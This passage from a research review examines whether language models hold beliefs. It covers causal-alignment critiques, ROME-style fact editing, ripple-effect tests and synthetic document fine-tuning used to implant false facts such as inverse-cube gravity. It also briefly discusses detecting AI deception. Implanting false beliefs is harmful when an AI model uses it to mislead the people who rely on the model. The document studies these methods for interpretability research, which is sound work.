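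If the experimenter first rescales the shortened vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is 5 again. But the same happens with the misleading direction, so in this network the test cannot distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

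Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments, and regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only make the model give the other prompt's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. These objections are good reasons to test directions on new examples, but they do not explain why patching the whole MLP has so little effect by comparison. That difference is the best evidence that the layer does not normally carry the information.

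The lookback study largely avoids this problem, because swapping whole residual stream vectors gave the same pattern as swapping subspaces. Steele and colleagues' routers are also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider patches less prone to the problem because everything the model computes at a token position passes through it. This is a better defence of the routers than the one Steele and colleagues give, which is that removing them from ordinary runs destroys the corresponding answers. Removal can have that effect even when a direction works through a dormant pathway. In the toy network, projecting the misleading direction out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0.

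### Alignments that fit any causal model

Distributed alignment search usually looks for directions, which restricts it to information that the network encodes linearly. Some information may have a more complicated encoding, which is a reason to allow more flexible searches. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider a search that can use any reversible function to turn a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. The experimenter swaps some of those numbers and converts the result back into activations. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some function of this kind aligns the two perfectly.

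One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated function can then identify which input the network received, calculate the causal model's variables itself, and set the activations to values that lead to the required output. The result is no evidence of how the network does the task. A powerful probe of the Othello network could go wrong in a similar way.

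Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with Pythia language models on the task with two names. With non-linear functions, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also found alignments for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

This matters when researchers search for a hidden encoding of beliefs, whose existence Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not rule out. If any encoding is allowed, an experimenter can find one even in a network with random weights, so finding one is not evidence that the network has beliefs. Experimenters therefore have to limit how complicated the encoding can be.

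The proof no longer applies if the alignment must be linear, but that requirement assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they encode some of it non-linearly. Without the requirement, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex an alignment to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They also found that the alignment needed for perfect accuracy becomes simpler as training progresses, so its complexity may reflect what a network has learned.

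Steele and colleagues answer the objection by keeping their alignments linear, comparing them with random subspaces, and looking for effects they had not trained the alignments to produce. For example, a subspace trained only to change answers about belief changed answers about reality almost as much. The lookback study's swaps of whole residual stream vectors involve no fitted alignment, so a flexible function could not have produced the answer "beer".

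## Editing weights to change a single fact

Weight editing, unlike activation patching, targets what Chalmers calls standing attitudes. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues used to make a GPT model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Causal tracing had led them to a hypothesis about where GPT models store facts, and they designed ROME to test it.

### Causal tracing

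Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and restores one activation to its value from a run without noise. The activation's effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".

Restoring activations in GPT-2 XL had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first effect is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state, restoring activations in the lowest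 layers no longer helped. The low layers therefore seem to act through the MLP layers above them.

They hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

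### How ROME rewrites an association

ROME changes only the second of the two matrices in an MLP layer. It treats this matrix, W, as a memory. The neuron values that enter the matrix are a key, k, and the vector that comes out is a value, v:

W k = v

One matrix can store many such pairs at once, at least approximately. Adding a new pair takes three steps:

1. Find the key, k\*. The experimenter averages the neuron values at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
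2. Find the value, v\*. Gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome". The search also tries to keep the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" the same, so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\* and disturbs its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The formula for the last step is:

new W = W + (v\* − W k\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

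The matrix C records which keys are common, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a layer has two neurons and two outputs, where the first output favours "Paris" and the second favours "Rome". Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), so the layer outputs (1, 0), which favours "Paris". We want it to output (0, 1) instead. The difference v\* − W k\* is (−1, 1), and the new W has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

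The new matrix returns (0, 1) for the tower, as intended. The Colosseum's key, (0, 1), is perpendicular to the tower's, so its output is still (0, 1). But a third landmark's key, (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with the tower's, so its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). It loses its Paris component even though the edit was meant to change only the tower.

For any key k, the output changes by:

(v\* − W k\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

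With C as the identity, the third landmark receives 60 per cent of the change meant for the tower. If its key is common in Wikipedia, C reduces that share. For example, if C has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), the third landmark receives only 9 per cent of the change. But the Colosseum now receives −64 per cent, which moves its output towards Paris, to (0.64, 0.36). No edit could protect both landmarks in this small layer, because a matrix that kept its outputs for both would also keep its output for the tower. A real layer has thousands of neurons and therefore more room, but it also handles far more subjects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations between a model's internal vectors are the main source of unwanted side effects.

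The key for "Eiffel Tower" depends only on the name and the text before it, because attention heads cannot attend to later tokens. The edited layer therefore adds much the same vector whatever question about the tower follows, and does not add the vector meant for the tower when the name is absent. This fits Thibodeau's finding that the edited model gives the new location only when the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower".

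### What the standard scores measure

To test their edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with which to replace true ones. They use three main scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for rewordings of the prompt.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still more probable than the new one. After the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, the Louvre should still be in Paris.

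Each score measures a property one would expect of a belief. The efficacy score measures whether the altered state guides output, and the paraphrase score measures generalisation. The neighbourhood score measures specificity, so it tests functional discreteness.

| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
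| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning, here ordinary training on the new statement, damages similar facts unless the change to the weights is limited, in which case it generalises poorly. ROME does well on all three scores. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying that Curie had invented the first vaccine, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

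These three scores are lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. ROME's new answers were more probable than the old ones by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts, but by 62.7 points on paraphrases. The scores also don't measure whether the model infers what follows from an edit, such as that the tower is in Italy if it is in Rome.

### Edits as belief updates

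Hase and colleagues had already tested some of these consequences in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). They treated edits as belief updates in models of about 100 million parameters that answered questions or classified statements as true or false.

The models were not very consistent even before editing. They gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5 per cent of the time on one dataset and 25.8 per cent on another. When a model correctly classified a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it was also right about a consequence, such as that a viper has a brain, 85.6 per cent of the time. But when a model denied the consequence, it should also have denied the original statement, and it did so only 16.5 per cent of the time.

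Ordinary gradient descent changed the target answer in at least 98 per cent of cases. The models then got about three-quarters of the consequences right. When the edited fact was about a person, however, the models kept fewer than half of their answers to unrelated questions about that person. Changing which award the chemist Mary Good received, for example, should not change where she studied.

Editing also made the models more consistent. Hase and colleagues used an editor trained partly on paraphrases to correct wrong answers. Agreement between answers to different wordings of a question rose from 61 to 95 per cent on one dataset and from 25 to 85 per cent on the other. An editor can therefore produce a fairly stable answer where the model had none, so a successful edit is not evidence that the model already had a belief on the subject.

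A belief graph shows how a model's answers depend on one another. Each point is a statement, and an arrow runs from A to B if reversing the model's answer to A changes its answer to B. One graph of 10,444 statements had 1.88 million arrows, and the connections looked essentially random. The most disruptive 5 per cent of edits each turned at least 211 right answers into wrong ones. When changing A changed B and changing B changed C, changing A changed C only 67 per cent of the time.

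Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. The graphs are weaker evidence for this than the tests on unedited models. Every arrow comes from an edit, and a more precise editing method might have produced far fewer arrows from the same model.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best, on average, in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found large effects. This seemed to support the hypothesis about where models store facts, but the two averages can agree even if tracing reveals little about any particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact.

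They used 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and applied ROME at nine layers between 1 and 28. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers. They then compared this with the success of the edit:

rewrite score = (probability of the false answer after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

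If an edit works best at the layer where the model stores the fact, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect. In GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that people usually edit.

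Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that zeroes representations instead of adding noise. These checks matter because ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last, which may have left little variation to predict.

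They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one version they erased a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, and in another they strengthened the fact. In the version closest to tracing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. Across all versions and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. The erasure result matters most to anyone who hopes to remove a belief, because knowing where a fact seemed to be did not help to erase it.

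Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and one strong addition may outweigh the rest. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. That fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store it. It is still puzzling that so many layers could, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

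They also point out that tracing finds the activations that carry information during a run, while editing looks for weights that can change the output. An activation at layer 15 might carry information that the weights at layer 5 supplied.

Tracing may also be too unstable to predict much about a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, reports that tracing located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. This is only one fact, but Li and Janson also showed that tracing results depend on how the experimenter hides the subject.

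Instability is probably not the whole explanation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effects had faded. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models. Dream's results would be expected if edits can override information from other layers. LLaDA's high correlation is consistent with the GPT-J result because it was calculated from layer averages, not individual facts. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) argues that even a very successful edit is weak evidence of location.

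### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model holds a fact in as few as two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search method to grammar. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron connected with "this" and "that" and another connected with "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same top layers as the supposed knowledge neurons, and the method localised grammar about as sharply as facts.

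Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The neuron seems to respond to which words usually occur together rather than to a rule of grammar. Silencing these neurons also changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Earlier tests of editing facts through knowledge neurons had found success rates between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent.

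Niu and colleagues tested ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. On larger sets of facts, nearly all the edits succeeded on the original prompt in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, but far fewer worked on reversed statements or synonyms.

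They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. The grammar results alone don't establish this, since a model could use similar mechanisms for grammar and for real knowledge. The failed inferences are better evidence, though some of the tests are stricter than others. The edited model also completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which is not clearly a mistake, because the edit didn't imply that Rome had stopped being Italy's capital. The answer about Ottawa is more clearly a mistake. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME changes an association in only one direction, so changing both takes two edits.

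### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the consequences of edits more systematically. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They check six things:

- Nicholas should now have Prince as a sibling.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Nicholas's profession.
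- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Nicholas.
- Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, should have the same new sibling.
- Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Prince's mother should be the same as before.

One study tested ROME, its successor MEMIT (which can insert many facts at once), and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate weight changes. It counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. The editors almost always handled alternative names well, with at least 86.8 per cent accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, however, each editor averaged below 40 per cent on reversing the relation, both kinds of combined question, and preserving other facts about the subject.

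Edits therefore fail to change some facts that should change, and often change facts that should stay the same, such as the identity of Prince's mother. Cohen and colleagues found that only 20 to 27 per cent of wrong answers after ROME edits were the original answer. The rest were new wrong answers, irrelevant text or replies such as "a mystery". On questions that followed logically from an edit, GPT-J scored 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because a model has learned more facts that depend on the edited one when the subject is popular.

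Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by 29 percentage points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. The models could evidently draw many of the inferences when the new fact was in the prompt, so weak reasoning does not explain all the failures after an edit. The prompted fact had more of the consequences of a belief than the weight edits did, although imagining something for the length of one prompt is not the same as having a standing belief.

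*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still finds a significant gap between success on the edited fact and success on related facts. One of its rules, that married people share a citizenship, is only roughly true. A person could reasonably not make that inference, so failing to make it is less serious than failing to infer that Prince is Nicholas's sibling if Nicholas is Prince's sibling.

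### Newer editors and stricter tests

Many editing methods have followed ROME. AlphaEdit (Junfeng Fang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the update to directions that a large sample of other keys does not use. The edit to Network B was similar, since it changed only weights that were multiplied by zero for the other 16 sentences. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit and eight other recent methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 edits per dataset.

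One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not". Llama edited with AlphaEdit on a version of CounterFact gave the new answer 95.6 per cent of the time on the ordinary prompts and 73.1 per cent on the negated ones.

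Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse on all four datasets, but their figures vary a lot. On one dataset, the edited Llama models gave the new answer to negated prompts only 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Language models may also have trouble with "not" even without editing, which one could check by measuring how often the original model completes the negated prompt with "French".

Their reverse test is more convincing. They edited the models with the statement that Darrieux's native language is *not* English and then asked what it *is*. On the same version of CounterFact, the models edited with AlphaEdit answered "English" 83 per cent of the time. The question contained no negation, so a general weakness with negated questions cannot explain this. ROME's design suggests a reason. "Not" comes after Darrieux's name, so it cannot affect the key, and the edit links the name to "English"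 with or without it.

The edited models were also asked whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. On the CounterFact edits, Qwen completed the sentence with the new answer 65 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the editing method, but classified the new statement as true only 27 to 37 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50 per cent.

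*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for a similar failure within a single answer, in which an edited model states the new fact, then explicitly denies it and does not return to it.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, explain why earlier tests overstated how well editing works. Many of those tests used teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier words of the answer while it writes the next one. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so an edited model that wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" could get full marks for "April 1st". When Yang and colleagues let Llama-2-7b-chat write freely after a single edit, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. *Revisiting Parameter-Based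 Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of teacher forcing.

### Damage from many edits

Successive edits with ROME quickly destroy one another, which should not happen if each belief were separate. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to three models and then let them answer freely. ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2 per cent or less. The best method, a simple form of fine-tuning, succeeded 23 to 53 per cent of the time. On average, only about 21 per cent of unrelated knowledge remained intact.

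Each edit adds a matrix that slightly changes the output for every overlapping key, and these changes accumulate. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), new edits can then interfere with old ones, and the weights can drift so far from their original values that the whole model collapses. The paper credits the success of several recent editors to a shared normalisation step, which can even let early edits make later ones more stable. In its experiments, two such editors made 20,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, also reports good answers after 20,000 edits, while competing methods lost earlier edits or produced nonsense.

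Durability still varies greatly. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces an editor that scored 67.3 per cent after 20 consecutive edits to Llama-3.1-8B but had fallen to 59.2 per cent after 40. *MEMOIR* (2025) gives these results for 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
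| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

These figures probably overstate how well the editing methods change one fact at a time. GRACE scores 0.99 on the edited prompts here, but when Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8b answer freely on the same dataset, it scored 0.036 after a single edit. GRACE and WISE also keep the original weights and store new facts in added memory modules. Even perfect results would show only that one can attach a separate record to a model, not that the model had stored the original fact separately.

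### Whether any editor changes just one fact

No editing method in these studies reliably changes one fact and everything that follows from it while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. MEMOIR comes closest on the standard scores, but those scores don't cover consequences, negation or judgements of truth, where other methods have done badly.

Weight edits can often change the answer a model gives after a particular name while preserving most answers about other names. This is some evidence that associations between names and answers are functionally discrete, but not that beliefs are. If an edited model writes that Darrieux's native language is English and then classifies that statement as false, the edit has not given it the new belief.

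An edited model's failure to draw the right inferences from a new fact doesn't prove that models lack separable beliefs, because the editing method may be changing the wrong thing. ROME fits its update to one prompt about one name, and its objective doesn't reward those inferences. Training a model on many documents that take the new fact for granted provides a much stronger signal for connecting that fact with the rest of what the model has learned.

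## How far an implanted fact behaves like a belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of invented texts that present a false claim as established fact. These could be guidebooks, news stories and textbook chapters that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and targeted weight edits. They measured belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

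A deep belief affects related tasks and reasoning, survives scrutiny and argument, and has internal representations like those of facts the model already knows. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions cover much of this, but none requires a belief to survive an argument.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In one, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. In another, Kansas voters approve a 2022 amendment that removes abortion rights from the state constitution, although voters actually rejected it.

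They used each description in three ways:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and the researchers kept the most convincing one.
- Targeted editing: they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit, one of the successors to ROME.
- Synthetic documents: they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

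The researchers tested generality by asking questions that never mention the implanted fact. For the cake fact, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built on a chain of assumptions. One such estimate is the cost of maintaining a bakery's equipment, which depends on how long its ovens last, which in turn depends on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

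Prompted models and models trained on documents usually applied the false fact, even to questions several steps removed from it. For example, a false law of gravity changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models with targeted edits mostly failed these tests, and inserting many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

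The document-trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. By contrast, Thibodeau's edit to the origin of cheese did not carry over to the French word *fromage*.

The variety of the documents seems to explain much of this. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had generated them. More variety barely changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. The size of the change to the weights mattered less. Even rank-one updates, the kind ROME makes, implanted facts well when training made ten passes through the documents, although this kind of training usually changes many matrices instead of one.

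### Facts under pressure

Prompted beliefs did much worse than document-trained ones when Slocum and colleagues told the models that recent training had taught them something false and asked them to answer from common sense. The prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model still said it had passed by 52 per cent to 48.

Document-trained models also stuck to most of their false facts when asked to find the error in a text and when debating for four turns with a model that argued for the truth. The main exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

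Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning about six of the implanted facts. It switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F, the implanted figure. The researchers suggest that training may never have rewarded such models for questioning what they firmly believe, which weakens this result as evidence of depth.

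On most measures, a fact's prior plausibility, measured by the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer, explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well implanted facts took hold.

### Telling implanted facts from real ones

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models represented the false facts as true. They trained truth probes on statements about unrelated subjects and applied them to each implanted fact and the true fact it replaced. After prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, except for the most implausible facts. The probes therefore gave similar results for prompted beliefs, which collapsed under pressure, and for trained ones, which mostly did not.

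In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the results for document training and shows how well the same kinds of fact held up in the larger model.

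| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges | Escaped the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | A 2024 uprising against Syria's government failed | Usually | All |
| Event before the training data ends | Kansas removed abortion rights from its constitution | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | None |
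| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | None |

The facts that escaped were also the easiest to implant. A model has no earlier belief about an event after its training data ends, so the documents don't have to replace one.

A probe can detect a false fact even if the model does not disbelieve it. The probe relied partly on features connected with how normal something is, and the synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up the documents' style. But it also relied on a feature that responds to "what if" scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions.

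### What a single edit leaves open

A test of generality needs a right answer to the question of what else should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often there isn't one. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and consider three possible consequences:

- The tower is in Italy.
- Somebody moved the tower from Paris to Rome.
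- The 1889 World's Fair, for which the tower went up, took place in Rome.

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Since Rome is in Italy, the edit implies that the tower is in Italy. The tower could have been built in Rome or moved there from Paris, and the edit does not favour either explanation. Someone who is very sure that the tower was built for a fair in Paris should think it was moved. What a model should conclude therefore depends on its other beliefs, which editing tests rarely measure.

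Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which leaves open whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which one is most similar. An edit also gives the model no source for the new fact, whereas a person who heard that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would want to know who said so.

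Synthetic documents avoid part of this problem because the description they are generated from can settle many consequences in advance. A description of inverse-cube gravity, for instance, can specify whether a year still has the same length. But some of the consequences tested later may already have appeared in the training documents, in which case the model did not have to infer them.

### An edited model and a Bayesian agent

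To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. They took people and other subjects from the database Wikidata and generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about them. In this corpus, where people studied affects their probable occupation. They trained a small transformer on the corpus and gave the same data to a Bayesian agent, which calculates an exact probability for each claim:

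probability of an occupation = sum over all schools of (probability of the school × probability of the occupation given that school)

In one edit, they changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who studied there are politicians, compared with 10 per cent of those who went to her original school. If the agent is now 95 per cent sure of the new school and gives the remaining 5 per cent to the old one, its probability that she is a politician is:

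0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.575

In the experiment, the agent's most likely occupation for Coates changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited transformer learned the new sentence about her education but did not make this change. It also did not accept a sentence stating that the new claim "is true".

Coates was typical. When an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same subject, the transformer always gave the agent's answer to the edited prompt, but its accuracy on the second fact fell from 97 to 1 per cent. Its accuracy on other subjects barely changed.

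Some of this failure comes from the transformer itself. Its probabilities were already inconsistent before the edit, because it had only 83 million parameters and had never learned what words such as "not" and "true" mean.

The Bayesian agent is also a debatable standard. Its formula predicts an occupation from the school alone, without using the corpus's direct statements about Coates's occupation. That suits this artificial corpus, where occupations depend on schools in just this way. In real life, a person who had often read that Coates was a Hollywood producer could reasonably keep believing it after learning that she had studied somewhere else. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that one could choose a different agent.

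They also question why such an edit should revise beliefs rationally. It is much the same as ordinary training to predict text, which doesn't require a model to work out what a new fact implies.

### Belief and acceptance

A lawyer can treat a client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Acceptance varies with the situation and the stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations.

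Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, because a state of either kind can carry the same content, affect what a model writes and be fairly consistent with other states. They raise the same problem for fragmented beliefs, where someone believes different things in different contexts.

Friedman and Duede propose studying behaviour across many settings before looking inside the model. They take the idea from a 2017 neuroscience article by John Krakauer and colleagues, which discusses fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had until then been stimulating the whole fish at once. When they observed the fish catching prey, they realised that prey disturb just a small part of the field, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have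 missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the conversation so far.

The depth tests already vary most of these, and one also varies the stakes. Slocum and colleagues put models in situations where the false answer would cause harm. For comparison, they told an unedited model to pretend the false fact was true. The pretending model gave the false answer in ordinary tests but was much less likely to do so when it would cause harm. The document-trained model kept to the false answer far more often on subtle technical errors and on events from before the end of the training data. If it had merely accepted these facts, it should have dropped them when the stakes rose, as the pretending model did.

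Friedman and Duede ask for this sort of behavioural evidence, which the ordinary truth probes could not have supplied. But probes can help if experimenters vary the context. When Slocum and colleagues told the models to scrutinise their beliefs and probed them again, the readings fell more for prompted facts than for trained ones. The objection is therefore convincing against probing in a single context, but less convincing against internal evidence in general.

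The inverse-cube model's behaviour fits fragmented belief better than acceptance. It treated the law as false when it criticised a text and as true when it solved a physics problem, though the stakes were no higher in the first task. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction to find an error made the model look for one.

It is harder to say whether the implanted facts respond to evidence as beliefs should. In the robustness tests, a model succeeds if it keeps asserting the implanted fact when challenged. That is desirable only if the arguments against the fact are bad, as they often were in the Kansas debate. For example, the opposing model argued that a margin of four points was too narrow to change the law at once.

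The document-trained models became much less likely to give the false answer when a web search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. But for most kinds of fact, unedited models moved about as far towards the false answer when the search returned the false account. The models may have been deferring to whatever authoritative text they had just read instead of weighing it against what they knew.

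### When the context changes the belief

This sensitivity to context makes it difficult to say what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) met this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* when they looked for clear examples of models deceiving people. If a model says one thing in one conversation and contradicts it in another, it might be lying. But the second prompt might also have changed its belief, in which case both statements could be sincere, or the model might be playing a character without trying to make anyone believe anything. Smith and colleagues think that for current models the question may not have a definite answer.

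Similarly, the unedited model that read a false account of the Kansas vote and then repeated it may have come to believe the account, or it may have been going along with a scenario that seemed fictional.

Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in closely related situations, as one would test an animal. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it changes tactics when its owner looks sceptical, it is more likely to be responding to what the owner thinks. But Smith and colleagues warn that training a model for an experiment doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to work out what the trained model believes.

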